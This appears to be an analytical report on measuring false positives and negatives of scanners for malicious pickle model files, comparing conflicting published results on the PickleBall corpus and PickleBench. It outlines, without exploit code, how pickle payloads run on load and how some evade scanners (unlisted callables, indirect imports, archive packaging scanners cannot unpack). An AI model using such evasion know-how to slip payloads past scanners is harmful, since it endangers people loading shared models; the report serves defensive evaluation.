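# Measuring the false positives and false negatives of model file scanners

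## How model file scanners work and how their errors are counted

A model file scanner is a program that inspects an AI model's file, usually without loading it, and reports whether the file seems dangerous. Several popular file formats allow a model to run code on the computer that opens it, so anyone who publishes a model in one of these formats can hide a small program inside, such as one that copies passwords or opens a remote connection. Scanners look only for such code. They do not check whether the model gives good answers, and a clean scan does not rule out a "backdoor" that someone trained into the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned.

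According to *PickleFuzzer* (2026), scanners are the most widely deployed protection for models saved in pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. Hugging Face, the largest public hub for sharing models, held 2.7 million models in April 2026 and runs several scanners on user uploads.

A scanner produces a false positive when it flags a harmless model and a false negative when it passes a malicious one. People waste time checking false positives and, if there are enough of them, learn to click past warnings. A false negative lets an attack through. The arithmetic for measuring either error is simple, but research groups disagree about what to count.

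### Why loading a model can run code

Pickle is the default format for weights in PyTorch, the main framework for building models, and it remains common even though safer formats exist. *Pickleball* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) estimated from file extensions that about 44.9% of popular Hugging Face repositories contained pickle models in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked only at popular repositories created in the year to June 2026 and found pickle in 9.3% of them. The two samples differ too much to compare directly, but the gap is consistent with pickle becoming less common in new uploads while old files stay in use.

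A pickle file is a list of instructions. To load the file, a small interpreter inside Python carries them out in order, using a stack of values that each instruction can add to or take from. Most instructions handle simple data, for example by putting a number on the stack or gathering several values into a list. GLOBAL and STACK_GLOBAL import a Python function or class and put it on the stack. REDUCE takes a function and its arguments off the stack, calls the function, and puts the result on the stack.

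Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* illustrates this with a harmless file, of which the following is a simplified version. The file stores one sentence of text, and somebody has added a few instructions at the front. When a program loads it:

1. An import instruction fetches `print`, the Python function that shows text on the screen.
2. The next instructions put the word "hello" on the pile as the argument.
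3. REDUCE calls `print`, and "hello" appears on the screen.
4. The remaining instructions rebuild the stored sentence and hand it to the program as usual.

The user got the sentence they asked for, but `print` also displayed an unrequested greeting. The same four steps become an attack if they call a function that runs system commands instead of `print`.

Python's designers deliberately let pickle files import and call functions, because restoring a saved object often requires a function call. Kellas and colleagues give the example of a class whose saved form names a function that reads the weights back into memory. Ordinary PyTorch models also contain import and call instructions, so the presence of these instructions is very weak evidence that a file is malicious. A scanner needs to examine which callables (functions or classes that a pickle file can import and run) the file uses and what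 it does with them.

A scanner can find out what a pickle imports without loading it, because Python's pickletools module lists the instructions without executing them. The scanner must first find the pickle data, which frameworks often wrap in a ZIP or TAR archive. If it unpacks the archive differently from the framework, it may miss the part that runs. Formats such as Safetensors and GGUF avoid most of the problem by storing only data. Some formats of the frameworks Keras and TensorFlow can also carry executable content, and a scanner built for pickle may not be able to interpret them.

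### How the scanners reach a verdict

Five scanners recur in the published evaluations. ModelScan, from the security company Protect AI, relies mainly on a denylist, a list of callables that it flags. A denylist keeps false positives down because it flags only callables known to be dangerous. But it misses any dangerous callable that its maintainers have not thought of, and Python's libraries contain a great many of these. ModelScan also covers Keras's H5 format and TensorFlow's SavedModel, as Ali and Case (2026) note in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*.

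Fickling, from the security firm Trail of Bits, instead uses an allowlist, a list of the only callables it accepts. To create a version for machine learning, the firm reviewed the imports in 3,000 pickle files from top Hugging Face repositories and kept the innocuous ones, according to its article *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner*. To qualify, an import must not be able to run code, read or change an object's attributes or items, fetch further Python objects, or start another round of unpickling. Fickling also has a much stricter default list, which, according to Qin and colleagues, permits only a few built-in callables such as `set` and `bool`. Almost any real model imports more than that, so readers of an evaluation of Fickling need to know which list it used.

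PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, combines both kinds of list and grades each import as known to be harmless, known to be dangerous, or unknown. An unknown import gets a milder warning than a dangerous one. The tool's PyPI page, *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions*, lists the command-line version's exit codes as 0 for no malware found, 1 for malware found and 2 for a failed scan, with no separate code for unknown imports.

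ModelAudit, from the company Promptfoo, has a broader scope than Fickling, which specialises in pickle instructions. It inspects the structure of model files for embedded security risks, according to *Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2026). ClamAV is an ordinary open-source antivirus program that compares files with signatures of known malware. Hugging Face runs every uploaded file through ClamAV, but according to the hub's documentation, ClamAV does not cover pickle exploits, so a "no issue" result is weak evidence that a pickle model is safe.

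A restricted loader loads the model but blocks any callable outside an allowlist, so the user gets either a working model or an error. The best-known one is PyTorch's weights-only unpickler, which was introduced in late 2022 and has since become the default. Its allowlist is short, and Kellas and colleagues found that 15.4% of 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories contained at least one model that it could not load. Their loader, PickleBall, is designed to reject fewer models. It analyses the source code of the library that made the model and derives an allowlist for that kind of model. Fickling can also act as a restricted loader, since one line of code makes Python check every import against Fickling's allowlist during loading.

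The remaining approach is dynamic analysis, which runs the model in a controlled environment and records its system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. ModelTracer, an early example, raises an alert when the model makes one of four calls that cover starting programs, opening network connections and changing file permissions. It treats reading and writing files as normal, so it misses payloads that do only that. ModelShield, which Ali and Case built, also feeds the model made-up input and matches the resulting calls against 195 patterns of attack. It flags a file only after an observable harmful action, so it avoids many false alarms over callables that look dangerous but do nothing, but it misses any payload that doesn't act during the test. Dynamic tools also have to execute a possibly malicious file,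 and Qin and colleagues left ModelTracer out of their comparison for that reason.

### Hugging Face's labels

Hugging Face shows the result of its pickle scan beside each file, together with the list of imports. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) reports that in 2024 the hub marked imports that run arbitrary code, such as `exec` and `eval`, as potentially malicious, and gave less suspicious ones a yellow, orange or grey flag. The results are now "safe", "caution" and "unsafe". "Caution" in effect covers imports that the scan cannot classify as safe or unsafe. Hugging Face maintains its lists of safe and unsafe imports on a best-effort basis and leaves the final judgement to the user.

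The middle label, "caution", is common. Among 8,859 recent files with a valid result, Qin and colleagues counted 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The hub flags 0.2% of these files if only "unsafe" counts as an alarm, and 34% if "caution" counts too (own calculations). Another 1,266 files that might have contained pickle had no valid result, and 685 of those turned out to be pickle models.

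Hugging Face also combines the results of several scanners, including ClamAV, PickleScan and commercial products from Protect AI and JFrog, into one overall label for a file. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that this label is the most severe one that any of the scanners assigns. This rule flags some attacks that only one scanner detects, but it also passes on every false alarm. The paper also describes uploading two working exploits in Skops, a format that none of the scanners supported. Protect AI's scanner returned "No issue", JFrog's returned "not a model", and the overall label was "Safe". According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, a missing badge can mean that the malware scan is waiting, is in progress or has failed.

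### The four outcomes and the measures built on them

To score a scanner, researchers need files that they believe are correctly labeled as benign or malicious. These labels are the ground truth. Comparing a file's label with the scanner's verdict gives four possible outcomes.

| | Scanner flags the file | Scanner passes the file |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious file | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN) |
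| Benign file | False positive (FP) | True negative (TN) |

The same table works for restricted loaders if a refusal to load counts as a flag, which is how Kellas and colleagues count it. For PickleBall, they apply a stricter standard to benign models, which must load and then give the same result on a test input as they do without protection.

Suppose a test set holds 100 benign files and 25 malicious ones. The scanner cannot read 10 of the benign files and 5 of the malicious ones. It flags 9 of the 90 benign files and 16 of the 20 malicious files that it can read. That gives 16 true positives, 4 false negatives, 9 false positives and 81 true negatives.

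| Measure | Formula | In the invented set |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning coverage | files with a verdict ÷ all files | 110 ÷ 125 = 88% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP ÷ (FP + TN) | 9 ÷ 90 = 10% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | FN ÷ (FN + TP) | 4 ÷ 20 = 20% |
| Recall | TP ÷ (TP + FN) | 16 ÷ 20 = 80% |
| Precision | TP ÷ (TP + FP) | 16 ÷ 25 = 64% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 0.71 |
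| Macro F1 | (F1 for malicious + F1 for benign) ÷ 2 | (0.71 + 0.93) ÷ 2 = 0.82 |

Recall is 1 minus the FNR. Precision is the fraction of alarms that are correct. Unlike the FPR, it falls when malicious files are rarer, even if the scanner behaves exactly as before. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low when either one is low. It ignores true negatives. Macro F1 includes them by computing a second F1 with benign files as the positive class and averaging the two. Here F1 is 0.71 and macro F1 is 0.82 for the same scan results, which is a good reason to check which F1 each paper reports before comparing their scores.

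### Three choices behind every score

Evaluators have to decide which outputs count as "flagged", what to do with files the scanner cannot read, and who labels the files. The table below shows the results of different choices for the same invented set of files. For the second row, suppose that the scanner graded 27 benign files and 3 malicious ones "caution", which the first count treated as a pass. For the last row, suppose that 4 of the detected malicious files only print a message, and that a second reviewer labels them benign.

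| Counting rule | FPR | FNR | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original count | 10% | 20% | 64% | 0.71 |
| "Caution" counts as flagged | 40% | 5% | 35% | 0.51 |
| Unreadable files count as passed | 9% | 36% | 64% | 0.64 |
| Unreadable files count as flagged | 19% | 16% | 53% | 0.65 |
| Four message-printing files relabelled as benign | 14% | 25% | 48% | 0.59 |

The scanner and the files are the same in every row.

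Deciding whether a scanner has flagged a file takes care. Qin and colleagues use each scanner's documentation to sort its output into two classes. Lan and colleagues distinguish six outcomes: detected, clean, format not applicable, scan incomplete, scanner error, and a finding unrelated to security, such as a remark about the licence. They also read the scanner's messages as well as its exit code. A script that treated every nonzero exit code as a detection would record PickleScan's failed scans as detected malware.

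Both groups leave unreadable files out of the error rates and report coverage separately. This is defensible, because a crash is not a wrong verdict, but the error rates can't be interpreted without the coverage figures. In Lan and colleagues' test on synthetic files, ModelScan scored a perfect F1 of 1.0, but it reached a verdict on only 67 of the 135 labelled groups of files. It did not finish 48 of the 70 malicious groups. If each of those 48 counted as a miss, recall would drop from 100% to 31% and F1 to 0.48 (own calculations). These lower figures are the right ones for a company that lets through files it cannot scan. A company that blocks such files is safe from those 48 groups but loses some benign models.

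A file's label can come from how the file was made, from someone inspecting it, or from other scanners. Lan and colleagues built their files themselves, so they knew what each was meant to do. Kellas and colleagues collected 252 benign and 84 malicious models, which have become a common test set. They took the benign models from popular repositories, with some manual checks, and most of the malicious ones from finds by two earlier scanning projects, so attacks that those projects missed were unlikely to be included. Qin and colleagues reused the collection but rechecked its labels, and they dropped one model labeled malicious after running it in a sandbox and finding it benign.

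Studies disagree about what the label should mean. Lan and colleagues distinguish malicious files from files that merely contain something able to run code, and they score scanners on detecting the malicious ones. Under that definition, a scanner designed to warn about every risky construct produces false positives even when it works as intended. The 2024 study of Hugging Face counted every model file saved by an unsafe method as one the hub's scanner should have flagged, and concluded that the scanner had missed 8,329 of 13,466, or 62%. That figure is a fair measure of how many risky files went without a warning, but it is not a false negative rate as defined above, because the study classified the files by how their makers saved them and not by what they did when loaded.

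## One labelled test set and the conflicting scores reported on it

Four research groups have run model file scanners on the PickleBall corpus, the 252 benign and 84 malicious models that Kellas and colleagues published in 2025. The corpus is public, and their paper won a Distinguished Artifact Award at CCS, a leading security conference, according to Purdue University (2025). The files barely change from one study to the next, so a scanner's scores shouldn't change much either. Some scores match exactly, but others differ too much for ordinary scanner updates to be a likely cause.

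### How Kellas and colleagues built the corpus

The team's loader needs a separate allowlist for each software library, so they chose libraries before choosing models. They sorted Hugging Face's pickle models by monthly downloads and spent about two hours searching the top 400 by hand for models whose documentation tells users to load them with a particular library. A library qualified if it loads pickle files, returns a model of a known class, and adds something of its own when that class builds on a general framework such as PyTorch. For each of the sixteen libraries that qualified, the team collected models with at least 100 downloads a month.

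Half of the benign models come from two libraries. There are 76 from sentence-transformers, which turns sentences into lists of numbers that a program can compare, and 51 from YOLOv11, which finds objects in images. The table shows the make-up of the benign set and how many models each of two restricted loaders could open.

| Library | Models | Opened by PyTorch's weights-only unpickler | Opened by PickleBall |
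|---|---|---|---|
| sentence-transformers | 76 | 76 | 76 |
| YOLOv11 | 51 | 0 | 15 |
| flair (text processing) | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote (audio processing) | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| YOLOv5 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| MeloTTS (speech synthesis) | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Ten other libraries | 73 | 73 | 73 |
| Total | 252 | 157 | 201 |

Ten models appear twice in the same repository version, once under sentence-transformers and once under the FlagEmbedding library. Repeating them is reasonable when testing PickleBall, which applies a different allowlist each time. But a scanner checks the same model twice, so for scanners the benign half contains at most 242 different models (own count).

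The files also resemble each other. In *SafePickle*, Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin (2026) described each file by how often each pickle instruction occurs in it and plotted the results in two dimensions. The PickleBall corpus formed tighter clusters than 727 files the researchers had collected from Hugging Face themselves. The plot alone is weak evidence, but it is consistent with a collection in which one library can supply dozens of models with nearly the same structure. A scanner that flags one of these models will probably flag many of them.

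Kellas and colleagues concede that a popular model could still be malicious. To reduce that risk, they favoured heavily downloaded models, checked the results of existing scanners, and manually investigated any unexpected callable that a restricted loader refused. The benign labels therefore depend partly on the same sort of tool that the corpus is used to test, though a person made the final decision in doubtful cases.

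Two earlier scanning projects found 82 of the 84 malicious models on Hugging Face. These models' payloads include code that reads sensitive files, opens network connections or gives an outsider remote control of the machine. The team wrote the remaining two models to get past scanners. One uses file-writing functions that the denylists don't cover, and the other reaches a forbidden function indirectly, through a module that the scanner treats as safe. ModelScan missed both. ModelTracer, the early dynamic scanner, caught the second, but only after the harmful call had run.

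One of the two earlier projects produced ModelTracer, so the selection should favour that tool, but it still missed 40 of the 84.

### The first set of scores

Kellas and colleagues tested two scanners and two restricted loaders on every file. They also tested PickleBall's allowlist for each of the 16 libraries against all the malicious models, and no allowlist let a payload run.

| Tool | Malicious caught | Benign flagged or blocked | FPR | FNR | F1 (own calculation) |
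|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 75 of 84 | 16 of 252 | 6.3% | 10.7% | 0.86 |
| ModelTracer | 44 of 84 | 0 of 252 | 0% | 47.6% | 0.69 |
| Weights-only unpickler | 84 of 84 | 95 of 252 | 37.7% | 0% | 0.64 |
| PickleBall | 84 of 84 | 51 of 252 | 20.2% | 0% | 0.77 |

ModelScan has the highest F1 here even though it missed nine malicious files, because F1 gives a false alarm the same weight as a missed attack. Someone who only cares about keeping attacks out would prefer either loader over ModelScan.

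The two loaders missed none of the 84 malicious files, but those files are not a random sample of malicious models. Even if they were, zero misses would still be compatible with a true FNR of up to about 3.5% (own calculation, at 95% confidence).

The team traced ModelScan's nine misses to three causes. Five files call functions that are missing from its denylist. Three fetch the harmful part while they run, so it never appears among the instructions that ModelScan reads. The last file contains more than one end marker, and ModelScan stopped at the first, before the payload. Python also stops there when it loads the file normally, so the file does harm only if another malicious program loads it in an unusual way. ModelScan was arguably right not to flag it.

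Another of ModelScan's original nine misses is doubtful because the model may contain no payload. Qin and colleagues rejected the malicious label of only one model, a copy of a RoBERTa classifier that judges the tone of a text. Ali and Case found no payload in it either, and they report that every static scanner they ran had passed it. It is therefore presumably one of the nine, although the three causes above all assume that a payload exists.

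The two files written to defeat scanners also raise ModelScan's FNR, from 8.5% (7 of 82, own calculation) to 10.7%. Which figure to use depends on whether the FNR should cover only attacks that people had already found or also some that an informed attacker could make.

Kellas and colleagues write in their discussion that ModelScan reported no false positives, but their results table lists 16. The later studies support the table.

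The loaders' false positives come from a few libraries. The weights-only unpickler blocked all 95 models from YOLOv11, flair, PyAnnote and YOLOv5, and opened every model from the other twelve libraries. Of PickleBall's 51 false positives, 44 came from the two YOLO libraries, mostly because those files refer to the library's classes under inconsistent names. The PickleBall team also edited the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand so that their analysis tool could read it, and an ordinary user would have to do the same.

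### Three later runs on nearly the same files

Ohayon and colleagues published the first of the later comparisons in February 2026. They describe the corpus as 255 benign and 82 malicious files, but both counts and the total differ from the original ones. The count of 82 may exclude the two malicious models that Kellas and colleagues wrote. Ohayon and colleagues do not explain the three extra benign files.

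Qin and colleagues (October 2026) merged the corpus with 715 other models into PickleBench, a benchmark of 959 benign and 92 malicious models. They report only combined scores for the existing scanners. They used the latest version of each scanner but give no version numbers. Ali and Case (November 2026) ran their scanners on all 336 files and list the versions.

The next table compares the three scanners that more than one group tested. An asterisk marks a figure calculated for this report from published totals or percentages.

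| Scanner | Study | Version | Malicious caught | FNR | Benign flagged | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Kellas and colleagues | 2024 snapshot of the code | 75 of 84 | 10.7% | 16 of 252 | 6.3% |
| ModelScan | Ohayon and colleagues | snapshot abc4b15 | 82 of 82* | 0% | 255 of 255* | 100% |
| ModelScan | Qin and colleagues | "latest" | 76 of 81 read* | 6.2%* | 16 of 253* | 6.3%* |
| ModelScan | Ali and Case | 0.8.8 | 75 of 84 | 10.7%* | 16 of 252 | 6.3%* |
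| PickleScan | Ohayon and colleagues | 0.0.30 | 69 of 71* | 2.8% | 19 of 255* | 7.5% |
| PickleScan | Qin and colleagues | "latest" | all that it read | 0% | about 95 of 253* | 38%* |
| PickleScan | Ali and Case | 1.0.4 | 79 of 84 | 6.0%* | 16 of 252 | 6.3%* |
| Fickling | Ohayon and colleagues | snapshot 3a46746 | unclear | 11.8% | unclear | 42.9% |
| Fickling | Qin and colleagues | "latest" | 82 of 83* | 1.2%* | about 250 of 253* | 99%* |
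| Fickling | Ali and Case | 0.1.11 | 2 of 84 | 97.6%* | 252 of 252 | 100%* |

### ModelScan: three results that match and one that doesn't

Kellas and colleagues tested a different version of ModelScan from Ali and Case, but both teams report identical counts. Ali and Case attribute the 16 false positives to `getattr`, a built-in Python function that fetches part of an object by name. ModelScan has `getattr` on its denylist because an attacker can use it to access something dangerous, but harmless models use it routinely.

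Qin and colleagues reclassified the disputed RoBERTa file as benign, which leaves 83 malicious and 253 benign files from the corpus; no other split matches their totals. They report that ModelScan read 833 of the 1,051 models in PickleBench and missed seven malicious ones, an FNR of 8.4%. Seven is 8.4% of 83, so ModelScan must have read 83 malicious files and 750 benign ones. Their FPR of 4.9% then means 37 false positives. These counts give an F1 of 0.776, which matches the published value.

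Qin and colleagues also report that ModelScan flagged 21 benign files among the models from outside the corpus. Hugging Face had marked all 21 "unsafe" too. Subtracting these from the 37 leaves 16 false positives in the corpus, the same number as in the other two studies.

The counts for the malicious files match almost as closely. Outside the corpus, ModelScan missed two attack files and couldn't read seven others. That leaves 76 catches, five misses and two unreadable files inside the corpus. Kellas and colleagues report 75 catches, as do Ali and Case. A small addition to the denylist could explain the extra catch, but nobody can check this without a version number.

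Three groups, using versions of ModelScan from 2024 to 2026, report the same 16 false positives. Ohayon and colleagues instead report that ModelScan flagged every file. Their F1 for it, 39.14%, is the score for flagging all 255 benign and all 82 malicious files (own calculation), so the result isn't a misprint in a single cell of the table.

The most likely explanation is a fault in the test script. The group counted a file as malicious if the "Total Issues" field in ModelScan's output was not zero. That rule is sound in principle, but the script would record a clean result as a detection if it read the wrong number or counted an error as an issue. The scanner also flagged all 648 benign files in the group's own collection. A denylist scanner that flagged every harmless model would be useless, and its users would have noticed.

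However, in a separate test on five working pieces of malware, the same group credits ModelScan with four detections, so their script did not turn every result into a detection. Perhaps the fifth scan failed outright and they recorded it as a failure, or perhaps snapshot abc4b15 had a bug that the other versions lacked. The group calls its experiment code proprietary and hasn't published it, so the cause remains unknown. Until someone reruns that snapshot, the 100% figure shouldn't count as evidence about ModelScan's false positives.

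### PickleScan: whether an unknown import is an alarm

PickleScan's false positive rate on the corpus is about 6% in one study and 38% in another, probably because the studies differ in how they treat imports that PickleScan grades as unknown.

Ohayon and colleagues used the "Infected files" field in PickleScan's output as a yes-or-no signal. Their percentages are consistent with PickleScan passing 236 of 255 benign files. Ali and Case tested a much later version, which also passed 236 benign files, out of 252. They say that PickleScan's 16 false positives are the same as ModelScan's. One of their explanations for PickleScan's five misses is that some callables were not on its list of dangerous imports, which makes sense only if a merely unknown import counted as a pass.

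Qin and colleagues report an FPR of 28.7% on all of PickleBench, which corresponds to 272 false positives. They report 177 for the models from outside the corpus, which leaves about 95 inside it (own calculation). They don't say how they treated unknown imports, but they note that PickleScan detected two of their own attack files only by flagging an unknown import. Since they count those two files as detected, an unknown import must have been enough for them to count a file as flagged, at least in those cases.

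If they applied the same rule throughout, there should be more false positives and fewer misses than in Ali and Case's run. There were about 79 more false positives, and misses fell from five to zero, although one of the five was the RoBERTa file that Qin and colleagues no longer counted as malicious. The total of 95 false positives is also suggestive, because the weights-only unpickler blocked exactly 95 benign models, which were all those from YOLOv11, YOLOv5, flair and PyAnnote. Models from these libraries import special classes that a general list of harmless callables would probably not include. We can't tell from the totals whether the two sets of 95 contain the same models.

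A newer version of PickleScan with a longer list of dangerous imports could also raise more alarms. That seems less likely to be the main cause, because versions 0.0.30 and 1.0.4 passed the same number of benign files. Running one version under both rules would settle it.

If PickleScan raises an alarm only for dangerous imports, it flags about one benign model in 16 and misses a few attacks. If it also raises an alarm for unknown imports, it catches all the malicious files it can read, but a person has to check more than a third of the benign models.

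The 2.8% FNR that Ohayon and colleagues report for PickleScan matches 69 of 71 malicious files caught, although they say they had 82. The detection rate they give for ClamAV, an ordinary antivirus program, also matches a total of 71. Eleven files seem to be missing from both runs, and the paper does not explain why. If PickleScan had missed all eleven, its FNR would be 16% (own calculation).

### Fickling: 2 malicious files caught, or 82

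Fickling's reported scores conflict the most. Ali and Case report that it caught 2 of 84 malicious files. Qin and colleagues report that it missed only one of the 83 malicious files it read. The nine malicious files it couldn't read all came from outside the corpus, so it caught 82 of the 83 in the corpus (own calculation). Both groups report that it flagged practically every benign model.

Qin and colleagues attribute the false positives to Fickling's strict default allowlist. With that list, Fickling caught 82 of 83 malicious files, but a program that flagged every file without opening it would catch all 83. A buyer can learn very little from the FNR of 1.2% without also seeing the FPR of 99%.

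Ali and Case say Fickling missed 82 malicious files because it can't parse PyTorch's archive formats and crashes on instructions it doesn't support. This could explain the misses if files counted as unflagged when the scan failed, but it doesn't explain why Ali and Case list all 252 benign models as flagged. PyTorch's own restricted loader opened 157 of the benign models, so most of them are PyTorch files. Fickling should have failed on many of these too, and they would then have counted as unflagged.

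Ali and Case may have counted every failed scan as a wrong answer, whatever the file's label. A crash on a malicious file would then be a false negative and a crash on a benign file a false positive, which would produce both halves of their result. They do not describe such a rule, so this is a guess. Alternatively, they may have handled the two groups of files differently before scanning.

Either way, the number is a poor guide to what Fickling can detect. In a separate part of the same study, the same version caught 33 of 41 malicious models from Hugging Face, including all 19 that were plain pickle files. Qin and colleagues got a verdict from Fickling on all 336 files in the corpus (own calculation), so nothing inherent in the files prevents Fickling from scanning them. The failures in the other study more likely came from the way the test script called the program, or from a change between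 versions.

The results from Ohayon and colleagues fall in between, with 88% of malicious files caught and 43% of benign ones flagged. Neither percentage is possible with whole numbers of files out of 82 and 255 (own calculation), so they must come from a smaller set, perhaps the files that Fickling managed to read. The group describes using Fickling's "rule-based warnings" about things like `eval` and system commands, but doesn't say which warnings counted. Ignoring the milder warnings, about imports that are merely off the allowlist, would explain why Fickling flagged far fewer benign models than in the other two studies.

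None of the three groups says it used the allowlist that Trail of Bits, Fickling's maker, compiled for machine learning. The scores on the PickleBall corpus are therefore almost no guide to how Fickling performs with that list. Trail of Bits has run its own test of the list. It tells users to extend the list when Fickling flags a file they know to be safe, and it plans to keep enlarging the list to reduce false positives.

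### Tools that only one group ran

The remaining scores on the corpus have no second run to confirm or contradict them.

| Tool | Study | FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelAudit 0.2.45 | Ali and Case | 2.4% | 36.1% |
| ModelShield | Ali and Case | 44.0% | 0% |
| DynaHug | Ali and Case | 0% | 100% |
| ClamAV 1.5.1 | Ohayon and colleagues | 73.2% | 0.9% |
| VirusTotal | Ohayon and colleagues | 92.3% | 7.2% |

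ModelAudit missed two malicious files, including the RoBERTa classifier. Ali and Case attribute the scanner's 91 false positives to several causes: it misidentified ordinary collections of weights as signs of a known vulnerability, issued warnings based on software versions, and misread the names of some model parameters as dangerous built-in functions. The first and last are mistakes. A warning about a vulnerable version may be correct and useful, and counts as a false positive only because the test set labels files by whether they are malicious.

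ModelShield, Ali and Case's own tool, missed 37 files, mostly because their payloads did nothing harmful when ModelShield ran them. DynaHug, a detector that learns what harmless models normally do, flagged all 336. Ali and Case used a version trained only on text-generation models, and it treated everything else as abnormal. Training it on other kinds of model might well change that, so its FPR here mostly reflects a mismatch between the training and test files.

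ClamAV's high false negative rate is unsurprising because it isn't built to detect pickle attacks. VirusTotal collects verdicts from dozens of antivirus programs, but Ohayon and colleagues sent it only a short fingerprint of each file, which retrieves any existing verdict without starting a new scan. A malicious model that nobody had submitted before would come back clean.

### How unreadable files change the score

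Qin and colleagues leave unreadable files out of their error rates, so ModelScan's published FNR of 8.4% is calculated from 83 malicious files. PickleBench has 92, and ModelScan returned no verdict on the other nine. A user who loads files that get no verdict would be exposed to those nine as well as the seven ModelScan missed, for a total of 16 of 92, or 17.4%.

The opposite policy is to block every file that the scanner can't read. ModelScan also failed on 209 benign models, which all become false positives under this policy. The table shows how much the scores depend on the policy. The second and third rows are this report's own calculations.

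| What happens to unreadable files | FPR | FNR | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as published | 4.9% (37 of 750) | 8.4% (7 of 83) | 0.776 |
| Passed | 3.9% (37 of 959) | 17.4% (16 of 92) | 0.741 |
| Blocked | 25.7% (246 of 959) | 7.6% (7 of 92) | 0.402 |

The published F1 is the best of the three because leaving a file out costs the scanner nothing.

PickleScan and Fickling read more than 98% of PickleBench, but the malicious files they couldn't read make a large difference to their FNRs. If unreadable files count as passed, PickleScan's FNR rises from 0% to 8% or 9%, depending on how one resolves a one-file discrepancy in the published totals, and Fickling's rises from 1.2% to 10.9% (own calculations). All three scanners failed to read seven attack files that Qin and colleagues had packaged in ways that the machine-learning software unpacks but the scanners don't. An attacker would choose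 such files, so an FNR that leaves them out omits the scanners' most serious failures.

A different denominator error seems to affect a preliminary test by Qin and colleagues on the models from outside the corpus. They give ModelScan an overall FNR of 0.4%, but it read only two malicious files there and missed both, which is an FNR of 100%. The 0.4% appears to be those two misses divided by all 499 files that ModelScan read, nearly all of them benign (own calculation). The F1 published with their main results confirms that the denominators there are correct.

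ModelScan read 334 of the 336 files in the PickleBall corpus (own calculation), so a test on that corpus alone would have shown almost none of its failures to read files. It read only 69.5% of 685 recent pickle models for which Hugging Face had no valid scan result. That selection favours files that are hard to scan, so the typical figure for new uploads is probably higher. Neither Kellas and colleagues nor Ali and Case report coverage on the corpus separately from errors, though doing so would have made little difference to ModelScan's score there.

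## Benign files: how the choice of models sets the false positive rate

Qin and colleagues ran one version of ModelScan on three groups of harmless models. It flagged none of the readable files in one group, 6.3% in another (own calculation) and 100% in the last. The denylist was the same each time, but the groups differed in how many of their files use a callable on that list. That number depends on the software that produced the models and on how the researchers chose them.

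An overall false positive rate is a weighted average over the kinds of model in the test set:

FPR = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Here w is the share of the benign files that belong to one kind of model, and r is the share of those files that the scanner flags. Each r depends on the scanner and on how people build that kind of model, while each w depends on which files the evaluator chose.

### The mix of libraries in the PickleBall corpus

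PyTorch's weights-only unpickler gives the clearest example, because its r is either 0 or 1 for every library in the PickleBall corpus. It blocked all the models from flair (18), PyAnnote (14), YOLOv5 (12) and YOLOv11 (51), and opened all the others. Its FPR of 37.7% is therefore the share of the 252 benign models that come from those four libraries. If Kellas and colleagues had collected 20 YOLOv11 models instead of 51, its FPR would have been 29% (own calculation).

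The next table shows the rate for other mixes and adds PickleBall, the team's loader. Only the first row and the results for single libraries come directly from the published counts; the rest were calculated for this report.

| Mix of benign models | Weights-only unpickler | PickleBall |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus as published | 37.7% | 20.2% |
| Corpus without YOLOv11 | 21.9% | 7.5% |
| All 16 libraries count equally | 25.0% | 12.3% |
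| Libraries weighted by monthly downloads | about 21% | about 11% |
| YOLOv11 only | 100% | 70.6% |
| sentence-transformers only | 0% | 0% |
| MeloTTS only | 0% | 25.0% |

The download row uses figures for March 2025. The PickleBall entry also assumes that the blocked models in each library are about as popular as the rest.

None of these mixes is right for everyone. A company that detects objects in images with YOLOv11 can't use the weights-only unpickler's default settings, while a company that only compares sentences would never see a false alarm with them. The mix can also change which loader looks better. PickleBall blocks fewer models than the unpickler in most of these rows, but someone who works only with MeloTTS, a speech synthesis library, would do better with the unpickler.

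Kellas and colleagues also surveyed a much larger set of repositories, where the unpickler's problem looks smaller. They took the 1,500 most popular of 4,553 repositories that offered only pickle models, and could trace the callables in 1,426. In 219 of these (15.4%), at least one model used a callable outside the unpickler's allowlist. The corpus would give the same percentage if it had about 29 models from the four blocked libraries instead of 95 (own calculation).

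The two percentages measure slightly different things. The survey counted a repository as a failure if any one of its models would fail, so the share of individual files that would fail could be quite different. It also compared lists of callables and did not load the models. Still, there is good reason to expect a higher rate in the corpus, because the team looked for libraries with their own model classes, and a short, general allowlist leaves out some of these classes.

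The causes differ too. In the survey, a few callables from NumPy and Hugging Face's Transformers library account for most of the disallowed ones, and the rest are spread across small libraries such as flair and YOLOv5. Adding those few common callables to the allowlist might therefore help many of the 219 repositories while leaving the corpus FPR almost unchanged. PyTorch's developers revise the allowlist, and Qin and colleagues note that its contents depend on the installed version, so an FPR for the unpickler needs a version number as well as a description of the files.

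### How PickleBench's authors chose their harmless files

PickleBench, the 1,051-model benchmark, takes 253 of its 959 benign files from the PickleBall corpus. The other 706 come from popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, which Qin and colleagues searched for file types that can contain pickle. They found 10,125 candidates, and Hugging Face had a valid scan result for 8,859 of them.

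The group then selected two sets of files:

- 685 files had no valid Hugging Face result but turned out to be pickle models. To establish this, the researchers tried to load PyTorch files in an isolated container and used other checks for NumPy and NeMo files.
- 21 files had the label "unsafe".

They inspected all 706 by hand with Python's pickletools module and found nothing malicious. This makes the labels fairly trustworthy, but neither set is a random sample. The search also turned up 8,838 files that Hugging Face had labelled "safe" or "caution", about 93% of the recent pickle models it found (own calculation), but the benchmark includes none of them.

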